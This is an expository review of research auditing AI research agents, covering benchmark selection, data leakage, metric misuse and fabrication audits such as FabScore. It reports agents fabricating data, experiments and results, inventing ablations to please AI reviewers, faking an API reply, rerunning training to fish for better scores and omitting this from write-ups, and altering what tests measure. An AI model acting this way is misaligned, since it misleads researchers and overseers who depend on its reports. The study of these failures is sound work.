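In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed controlled tests for four faults and ran them on the second version of The AI Scientist and on Agent Laboratory. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea from a user, reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares data, runs experiments and writes a report. The user can give feedback at any stage.

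Luo and colleagues invented a new task, because a good result on a familiar one might only mean that the model had seen the data in training. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labeled examples.

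The first fault is choosing easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random five-letter names and asked it to pick four. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset. When the prompt included those scores, 47% of The AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy data. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, although their order was random.

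To test for data leakage, where a method learns from the test data, the auditors secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In those runs it had generated its own data or used only part of what it was given, rather than learning from the test data, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A paper that appears to report results on one dataset when the code used another counts as fabrication.

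In the third test, the prompt defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colors. Errors in the test labels lowered one score more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the higher score. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten where that score was lower. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist used neither measure and reported others it had chosen itself.

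Both systems did worst on the fourth fault, selective reporting. A test set gives a fair score only if it isn't used to choose the method. Suppose a system tries five methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and luck typically moves a test score by about one point. The best of the five will score about 71.2% on average, so a paper that reports only that method will overstate its accuracy. In both systems, a language model that can see the test scores chooses which experiment to carry forward.

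Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist chose that experiment in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after. It had never chosen the experiment with the worst training and validation results, but did so in 49% of trials after the reversal. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. The rate at which it chose the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and the rate for the one with the worst rose from 1% to 10%.

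### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults afterwards. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor judged the projects from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
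|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor learned almost nothing from the papers, and the design of the test may partly explain why. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the fault in it. The logs and code still added 15 to 16.5 points for the other two faults, which did occur in the real output.

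An accuracy of 74% is also too low to rely on. With access to all the material, the auditor caught 78% of the faults but raised false alarms on 30% of the clean projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false.

### Ablations that nobody ran

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a narrower task. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, and edits the code until it beats the original result. It uses Claude Code, an agent that can handle projects with many files, for programming and writing. The team released three of the system's papers, which received an average score of 5.75 from an automated reviewer, compared with 2.75 for papers by the second version of The AI Scientist.

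The team then compared the three papers with the code and results. It found no invalid methods and no citations of nonexistent papers. But at least two of the three described extra experiments that the system had never run, although the prompt explicitly forbade this. These invented experiments tended to appear in secondary material, such as ablations, rather than in the main results. Miyai and colleagues consider this especially tricky because even human reviewers can miss them unless they check very carefully.

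The team also saw one way that fabrication starts. The system revises its drafts in response to comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer complained of too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. An instruction in capital letters not to invent data or results was not enough to prevent this. Giving the agent detailed, well-organized summaries of the real experiments helped more. The team also had software convert the ablation results directly into tables, which substantially reduced errors in copying numbers.

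For one of the three source papers, the system had written drafts that scored higher than the one the team released, but the team found more invented numbers and claims in them.

Some false results involved no fabrication. One task was to distinguish images of familiar categories from all other images. Test programs in this field usually process the two kinds in separate batches, and the coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted scores using statistics of the whole batch. Since each batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics contained information that would not be available in real use, and performance appeared to improve. An auditor comparing the paper with the execution log would find no discrepancy. Miyai and colleagues recognized the mistake because they knew the field well, and Miyai had co-written the paper the system was trying to improve on.

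### Tasks with no honest way to finish

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, tested how models behave when something they need is missing. They wrote 33 scenarios in 11 categories, and each scenario had a trap. A data file might be empty, a lab notebook might be missing steps, or the agent might have no access key for a service the task requires. The agent had basic tools for running code and writing files, and it had to analyze the material and write a report. Seven models attempted every scenario, and the researchers graded the reports and logs against checklists they had written in advance.

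Yang and colleagues say that admitting failure was the only correct response in every scenario, which seems too strong. An agent can honestly train a classifier on data with some wrong labels, for instance, and no model failed the scenarios of that kind. The scenarios with empty files and missing keys are better tests.

The graders found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs, or about 16%. The headline rate of 34% also includes reports that were poorly done but not dishonest. Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed one of the 33 scenarios, GPT-5.2 two, DeepSeek V3.2 three, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Qwen3.5 six, GLM 5 Pro seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro twelve. Small differences between models mean little, because each category has three scenarios and there is no measure of whether different graders would agree, but Kimi's result stands out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models.

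Even Claude, the model with the fewest failures, fabricated data. It reported loading 2,400 rows from a file of sensor readings that contained only column headings, gave figures for vibration and temperature, named four machines that appear nowhere in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another scenario, Qwen lacked the key for an AI service it was supposed to use, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message ID and usage statistics, and based its report on that reply.

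Yang and colleagues ran three missing-data scenarios three times with each of seven models. In two of the scenarios, six models generated artificial data in all 36 of their runs, while GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, did so in none of its six. No model invented data in the third scenario, which included a week of real data. These run-by-run results contradict the paper's statement that all seven models generated artificial data when the real data was missing.

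Those instructions made honesty difficult. The prompt forbade "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The agent had a command for quitting an unsolvable task, but the prompt described its use as a project failure. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish and repeated the runs, the models still generated data in 35 of 63 runs, compared with 36 before, but they concealed it in only two, compared with 13 before.

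Clearly labeled artificial data is not fabrication, so most of the fabrication in these scenarios depended on the prompt. However, disclosing a problem doesn't make a report sound. Agents often admitted a problem in the limitations section but left the findings and recommendations unchanged.

### Why these systems fabricate

These systems are built to produce papers and have few ways to stop without one. An experiment that fails outright can end a run, as five did for Beel and colleagues, but once the writing starts, the system has a results section to fill. Yang and colleagues argue that training tends to reward models for finishing a task rather than declining it. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why removing the pressure from the prompt barely changed how often the models generated data.

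The writing model may also have little information about the experiments. In the second version of The AI Scientist, a language model summarizes the experiment journal for the writing stage, according to the supplement to the *Nature* article *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). If the summary leaves out a setting or a failed run, the writing model has to omit it or guess. This fits the finding by Miyai and colleagues that fuller summaries worked better than forbidding the model to invent things.

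Nothing later in the process reliably catches a wrong guess, because none of The AI Scientist's automatic checks compares the numbers and experiments in the text with the execution log. Software detects crashes and timeouts, a vision model looks for unclear figures and captions that do not fit them, and a LaTeX compiler reports formatting errors. The automated reviewer then judges the PDF. An invented ablation does not stop a paper from compiling, and it may raise the reviewer's score.

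In Lean, an invented step produces an error message. In Jr. AI Scientist, an invented experiment could produce a better review.

Part of the missing comparison would be easy to add. The second version of The AI Scientist already stores the code, results and error messages of every experiment in a machine-readable journal, so a program could check whether each number in a table appears there. Prose is harder to check, because someone has to work out which run, if any, a sentence describes. An agent can also create false evidence during the run, as Qwen did, and then the paper and the saved files agree. An auditor would have to read the code to see where the reply came from. Such an audit takes much more work than reading the paper, so most of these studies covered only a handful of papers, too few to establish how often finished papers misreport their own experiments. An audit of 144 AI-written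 papers gives a better estimate.

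## Fabrication in 144 AI-written papers checked against their code

In *FABSCORE* (ICML 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues audited 144 AI-written papers. They built a tool, FabScore, in which an AI coding agent checks each number in a paper against the code that should have produced it. The papers contained 6,978 such numbers. FabScore verified 50.0% of them and classified 21.2% as fabricated, meaning that they contradicted the code or its output. It could not classify the other 28.8% either way.

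### Four stages and six verdicts

The agent first lists the paper's claims. It treats every figure, and every numerical result in the tables and the results section, as a separate claim, such as "Table 2, Model X, Accuracy: 90%". It skips settings, such as the batch size, and statements without a number, such as "our method performs better".

Next, the agent reads the code without running it. This settles some claims, either because a saved results file already contains the number or because the code plainly differs from the paper's description. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the image or regenerate it, since a finished image in the repository is not enough.

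In the third stage, the agent runs the relevant experiment for each claim that is still open and compares the output with the paper. It had a single GPU, so long experiments were often out of reach. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

- Verified: the code, saved results or a new run support the claim.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from the data the paper describes.
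- Experiment fabrication: the code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper.
- Result fabrication: the data and procedure match the paper, but the number does not.
- No code files: nothing in the repository relates to the claim.
- Insufficient evidence: some relevant material exists, but too little to decide.

The last two make up the unverifiable 28.8%. A claim with several faults gets the label of whichever fault comes first in the order data, experiment, result.

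FabScore labels a claim as fabricated only if the agent finds something that contradicts the paper, so missing code alone is not enough. This protects people who forgot to upload a file, but it also lets some invented experiments avoid the label. If a system describes an ablation that it never ran, as Jr. AI Scientist did, and the repository contains no trace of it, FabScore labels the claim unverifiable.

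### How reliable the verdicts are

Six experts with experience in AI research checked the tool's fabrication detections on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%. (The number of detections equals the number of papers in the full audit by coincidence.) Seeing the tool's explanations may have made the experts more likely to agree, but they confirmed only 270 of 337 detections (80.1%) when OpenAI's Codex did the checking instead of Claude Code. Codex tended to call a claim fabricated when the evidence was merely incomplete, so Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full audit.

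Nobody searched the papers for fabrications that the tool had missed, so its recall, the share of all fabrications that it finds, is unknown. The Codex results suggest that its recall isn't high. On the same 30 papers, the experts confirmed 128 more fabrications from Codex than from Claude Code. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code missed at least that many, nearly half of the 270 that Codex found. The true rate of fabrication in the 144 papers is therefore probably higher than 21.2%.

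The labels are less reliable than the detections. The experts agreed with Claude Code's label for 119 of the 142 confirmed fabrications. In most of the other 23, Claude Code attributed the problem to the reported number, but the experts traced it back to the experiment.

### Fabrication rates by source

The papers come from three automated research systems and one conference. The oldest system is the first version of The AI Scientist, which edits a working template.

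MLR-Agent is a simpler system that starts without any code. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test language models on research topics from machine-learning workshops. A language model proposes an idea and a plan, a coding agent runs the experiments, and a language model writes the paper. Seven of the ten test tasks were on trustworthy AI. In eight of the ten, the coding agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. According to the execution logs, it often did this after its code had failed, even when its instructions forbade fabrication.

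Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each one, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48. People could be co-authors, and fewer than a quarter of the submissions reported at least 95% AI work at every stage. Some of the fabrications in these papers may therefore be partly human work.

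FARS, from the company Analemma, is the newest of the systems and ran in early 2026.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
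| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The 11.7% for accepted Agents4Science papers is misleadingly low because FabScore could check less than a third of their claims. Of the claims it could check, about 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The accepted papers still had a lower rate, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests. The sample also excludes 21 of the 48 accepted papers because they had no code available.

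MLR-Agent's fabrications were concentrated in half of its papers. Those 15 papers contain about 270 fabricated claims, or 18 each, which is about as many claims as its average paper makes in total. So when MLR-Agent fabricated anything, it probably fabricated nearly everything, as one would expect if the experiment had failed and the agent had made up a full set of results. The AI Scientist's 13 affected papers average about 14 fabricated claims each, out of roughly 40 claims in a typical paper. The AI Scientist fabricated no data, probably because its templates come with fixed datasets.

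### An example of each type

Submission 307 to Agents4Science, which the conference rejected, contains fabricated data. It presents a method for spotting anomalies in networks that change over time. In a section on real datasets, it claims a 15–30% relative improvement over older methods in F1 score, a common measure of accuracy. The repository contains no such comparison on any real dataset. The new method's scores, which the paper presents as results on real data, were typed into the code as 0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65, and a comment there mentions creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

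Submission 220 is an example of experiment fabrication. It reports a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5 points for a method named BiCA. The paper defines the success rate as the share of episodes that reach the goal within a step limit, but the evaluation script never counts episodes. It simulates the results with a random number generator, starting from a fixed rate of 0.85. Anyone who re-ran the script without reading it would get a number close to the published one and might conclude that the result was sound.

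In the example of result fabrication, a FARS paper reports a difference of about 10 percentage points in the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a detector catches. The results file for that setting records 2.2 points, and no file in the repository supports a figure near 10.

Experiment fabrication is the most common type, accounting for 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort these 1,174 claims by cause. In 44.6%, the code used simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment, as in Submission 220. Another 24.0% came from a wrong formula or metric, and 18.8% from code that skipped steps or ran them in a different order from the paper. A wrong formula in a human paper would normally count as a mistake, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for it, even under a definition that ignores intent. Counting only hard-coded or simulated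 values and mock data presented as real leaves about 590 claims, or 8% of all the claims in the audit.

Only 206 claims are result fabrications, and in 85.9% of these the number in the paper contradicts a saved log or results file. Automatically comparing papers with logs would therefore catch only about one in eight of all the fabrications in this audit, because in most of the others the code itself produces the false number.

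### What the AI reviewers missed

FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the 54 Agents4Science papers. Chen and colleagues then had a language model search the conference's AI reviews for criticism of each claim. The reviewers had questioned 142 of the claims, or 13.8%.

| Type | Fabricated claims | Questioned by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
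| Result | 117 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 13.8% |

The reviewers did worst on experiment fabrication, which is the hardest type to see in the text. In 31 of the 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim (63.3%), the reviewer noticed that the paper contradicted itself, for example by giving different numbers in the abstract and a table. Only two reviews (4.1%) compared the paper with code. The others pointed to mathematically implausible values or a lack of quantitative evidence.

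The organizers had not designed the reviewers for this job. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the organizers adjusted the reviewers' instructions until the AI scores tracked human scores on papers from ICLR, a conference where reviewers normally assume the authors ran their experiments. One of the three AI reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also far too generous. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected the experiments were unfinished or the paper showed only the favorable results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that AI reviewers tend to inflate the scores of AI-written papers and reward confident overclaiming.

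The 13.8% figure slightly understates how well the reviewers did. A fabricated claim counts as caught only if a review criticizes that particular claim, and one hard-coded script can produce dozens of claims. A reviewer who objects to one of them has given the organizers a reason to check the rest. Forty-nine reviews raised a fabricated claim, a fairly large share of the 114 that the 38 papers would have had at three AI reviews each. Still, 16 of the 27 accepted papers in the audit contained fabrication, even though human experts had also reviewed the highest-scoring submissions.

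Access to the code seems to matter more than whether the reviewer is a person or an AI. FabScore's own agent is a language model, though a newer one than the conference used. In the MLR-Agent study by Chen, Xiong and colleagues, an AI judge with the code and logs found more invented results than human experts who mostly read the papers. The experts caught only results that were implausible on their face, such as a score of 0.65 where random guessing should have given about 0.5.

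### Why FARS had so few fabrications

FabScore classified only about five of FARS's 1,352 claims as fabricated. All were result fabrications, spread over three papers. This is a much lower rate than that of any other source.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first public run, which produced 166 papers in 417 hours at about $1,120 per paper. The team suggested nine starting topics and let the system choose others. The largest topic it added was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers.

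FARS turns each research proposal into a machine-readable list of experiments. A separate program gives these to the experiment agent one at a time, so the agent cannot quietly drop or change a task. A second agent checks the plan for each experiment against the proposal before anything runs. Afterwards, software checks that the outputs are complete, and the results go to a fixed location. Before writing starts, an analysis agent links each central claim to the experiment that supports it. The system later checks the numbers in the draft against the saved results.

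There is also less incentive for FARS to invent a success, because it can report a negative result when an experiment clearly tests a hypothesis and the hypothesis fails.

Chen and colleagues suggest that more advanced models and the multi-agent design explain the low rate. Better models probably helped, but their comparison lists FARS's models as unknown, so the audit can't separate the two explanations. The complete logs also matter because they give the writing agent real numbers to copy. They let an auditor check FARS's claims too, which is why only 1.7% of them were unverifiable.

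Another audit also suggests that a system's design makes a difference. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 75 papers by five systems on the same five computing problems. Their own system, also called ScientistOne, attaches a source to every factual claim before it writes the paper, then checks the draft against those sources. Its reported scores matched a re-run in all 12 papers checked, while the lowest rate among the other systems was 42%. Its description of the method matched the code in 14 of 15 papers, compared with 20% to 80% for the other systems. But the team designed both its system and the audit around the same standard, so an outside audit would be more convincing.

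There are also signs that FARS papers contain more fabrication than the 0.4% figure suggests. Tang and colleagues gave volunteer experts the code, logs and raw results for 140 of the papers. The reviewers recorded integrity violations in 39 papers, or 27.9%, whereas FabScore found a fabrication in 10.0% of papers. Some of the difference arises because the reviewers also looked for problems outside FabScore's scope, such as citations of nonexistent papers. But 20 of the reviews that recorded a violation reported methods or baselines that did not exist or did not match the code. FabScore found no experiment fabrication in its 30 FARS papers. Its sample may have happened to contain none, or it may have missed some.

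Large collections of saved results can also hide misattributed numbers, which appear in the agent's files but belong to a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numbers from papers by other research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way, and a simple search for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these. FabScore's instructions require its agent to match each file to the exact claim, which should prevent many such errors. Still, a language model given the same evidence as the study's rule-based program accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers as the program did.

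### Real experiments that do not support the conclusion

FabScore does not test whether an experiment supports the conclusion the paper draws from it. It checks numbers one at a time and ignores sentences without numbers, where many conclusions appear. For example, it would verify both training times in the AI Scientist paper that treated a one-second difference as evidence of energy efficiency, if those times were real.

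Other failures of this kind are harder to spot. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce known machine-learning results in 30 long runs. Some agents secretly replaced a component with a lookup table or a function that already held the answer, which an audit like FabScore could catch by reading the code. Others ran the right method at too small a scale for its advantage to appear, then concluded that it didn't work. A paper could describe such an experiment and its results accurately but still reach the wrong conclusion. To notice the error, a reviewer has to know at what scale the method should start to help.

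Better records don't solve this problem either. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that tracks the evidence behind each claim. Its records were more often good enough to verify what the papers said, but separate checks were still needed to establish which part of a method caused an improvement and whether the improvement carried over to other benchmarks.

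Human reviewers of FARS often found such weaknesses, even though nearly all the numbers were real. In 22.7% of the reviews, the experts described flaws in the experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or unfavorable runs left out of the paper. In 17.7% they objected that the paper's conclusions went further than its results supported, and in 46.8% that the method was tested too narrowly. The average rating was 3.17 out of 10, with 6 the threshold for acceptance.

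## Newer agents on open research questions

Two studies from 2026 gave frontier agents open research questions and generous budgets. The agents' code worked and their numbers mostly came from real experiments, but their write-ups still claimed more than those experiments supported. The audits above had left open whether stronger models would have the same faults, because most of the systems they covered ran on models from 2024 or 2025, and FARS, the newest, misreported very few of its numbers.

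### Two tests with hidden answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one research question from each of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They chose papers that were not yet public to prevent the agent from looking up the answers. They then asked each paper's lead author to review the agent's answer as a conference submission, a method they call shadow evaluation. Its main advantage is that the reviewer has already spent months on the same question.

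One question was about personas, the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and the difference between the old and new weights is a direction in the space of possible weights. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be used to measure and control a persona. The other question was about prior-fitted networks, which use a table of labeled examples to label new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that uses the network's internal workings and ignores harmless changes in the data.

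Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and hand work to subagents. Each had a Linux machine, web access, GPU credits, $3,000 for model calls and five days, which the team later extended to six. The team worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end, but nobody helped with the research itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique, a way to train a language model further after its initial training, that would beat the score of a strong existing baseline. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and both worked without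 internet access.

### The code ran

In Beel and colleagues' audit of The AI Scientist, five of the 12 experiments never ran because the system could not fix its own errors. The Opus agents, by contrast, searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed a person's help with only one technical problem, the OpenClaw bug. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it.

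This surprised people who knew the field. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Agents have also improved at ordinary research work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

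### Real numbers from fished results

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw model calls and all their saved code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. For example, the persona agent dropped its headline finding after testing a rival method with the same training budget as its own. The agents did clearly better than Jr. AI Scientist, which described experiments it had never run, although its prompt forbade this.

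The papers may have been less clean than that suggests. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on prior-fitted networks, noticed that its main text and appendix described different statistical tests behind the same alarm. If both passages refer to the same results, at least one is wrong, and an audit like FabScore might count that as experiment fabrication. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, which is a narrower category.

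The agents in Epoch AI's test behaved worse. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Luck alone can then make a useless method appear to help, as it can when choosing the best of several methods by test score.

The transcripts show both models recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the scores. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye call the behavior probable reward hacking, though they are unsure how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

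Each of these scores could have come from a real run, so a program that compared the write-up with the saved results would find the number and accept it. To catch the problem, somebody had to find out how many runs the agent had made and why, which was recorded in the transcripts but not in Sol's write-up.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it also made training much slower, and its gain probably came from older techniques that Sol had access to. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that the task did not allow. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

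Sol reported its results more honestly in the other study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about prior-fitted networks with Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. This may be because the tasks differed. A negative result can still make a paper, but Epoch AI had asked for a score above the baseline, which a method that adds nothing can't reach. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

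Other evaluations of Sol suggest that the honest run was not typical. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation for GPT-5.6. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task, in hours of human work, Sol can complete half the time. According to Buntz, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and said it had detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

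Greater ability doesn't seem to stop models from gaming their tests. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, compares Fable, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at speeding up the training of an image classifier. Only Fable beat the previous record. All three tried to change what the test software measured, and Fable was the most persistent and ingenious.

### Conclusions that did not follow

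Both original authors rejected the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Nguyen gave the paper on prior-fitted networks a 1, a strong reject. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper a 2.

Nguyen's main objection was to the agent's conclusion that no signal from inside the network would work better than methods that ignore the internals. The agent had tried only a handful of internal signals, and their failure is weak evidence about the rest. Nguyen called the conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He did not dispute the experiments, and in his own experience the signals the agent tried do not work either.

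The paper also proposed its own alarm, which used only the network's predictions. It beat two published detectors on data the agent had altered artificially. On data with real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing), and the paper did not compare it with the published detectors there. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to an existing method or part of another.

The persona paper had similar weaknesses. The agent picked five traits by hand, such as formal and cheerful, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Training a model on cheerful text will make it use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed, so Africa called the measure potentially circular. Small, homemade training sets probably also explain why the agent failed to produce the harmful behavior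 it wanted to study.

Africa and Nguyen may have judged the papers harshly because they knew an AI had written them and because they had their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of his own paper. But the objections above do not depend on preferring another approach, and AI reviewers with no rival paper to defend raised many of the same ones. Africa and Nguyen also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and Africa found one result surprising. Training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly.

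In Epoch AI's test, both write-ups overstated how new the agents' mechanisms were and how well they worked. They described the mechanisms at length, although these did very little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader would still have come away believing that the agent had invented something useful.

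### Many rejections and no change of course

The Opus agents had plenty of warning about problems in their papers. Each could get reviews of its draft from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The subagents never recommended acceptance. In the final review of the paper on prior-fitted networks, the subagent objected that failures with six hand-designed statistics do not show that internal signals have no advantage. The agent submitted the paper despite this objection, which is nearly identical to Nguyen's.

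The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running a better experiment or trying another idea. This made the papers more honest, and Nguyen praised the thorough account of limitations, but the papers were still unsound. Africa found the prose so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The agents in Yang and colleagues' scenarios had also often disclosed problems without changing their conclusions.

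The subagents' reviews usually recommended a "weak reject", which was more lenient than the human verdicts, and listed fatal problems next to trivial ones. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite the other reviewers' doubts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help train better research agents, because these ones identified so many of the real problems. But they also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

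The agents did not fail for lack of money or time. They spent $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and never returned to the search. Sol made the opposite mistake in the repeat run. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write.

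The study's design contributed to the problem because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question. This may have pushed the agent with no working alarm to argue that nobody could build a good one from the network's internals. A human researcher with four days left would more likely have tried something else.

### What newer models changed

Some things improved. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the original authors. With more reasoning, its literature reviews impressed both authors, and its writing was better but still bad. Sol then found and used a dataset with real changes, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But Sol's experiments were also too small, and it contributed nothing new.

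Epoch AI also tried two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They could therefore recall SDPO instead of inventing it, but neither matched its full gain. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, gave up after several discouraging experiments, and presented as its main innovation a different change that accounted for little of its score.

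Astra's higher score is therefore weak evidence that newer models are better at inventing methods, and Owen and Bye attribute most of the increase to memory. The write-ups are more informative, because two newer models still misdescribed where their results came from, even on an easier version of the task.

The evidence covers only two research questions and one training method. The core team behind the shadow evaluations discloses that several of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same restrictions applied in Epoch AI's test, they could explain part of Fable 5's poor result.

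Neither study includes the models that came out in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is only indirect evidence about research, since a model can fall short of that standard for many reasons other than overstating a result.

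## AI agents working on alignment problems

Alignment researchers have started giving some of their work to AI agents, which provides direct evidence of how well agents do it. The main studies come from Anthropic and its fellowship program and have several researchers in common. The agents beat human researchers at raising a score that people had defined in advance. But almost all the models did no better than guessing when they had to judge which research proposals were better, with expert opinion as the only standard.

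### Ten failures with public benchmarks

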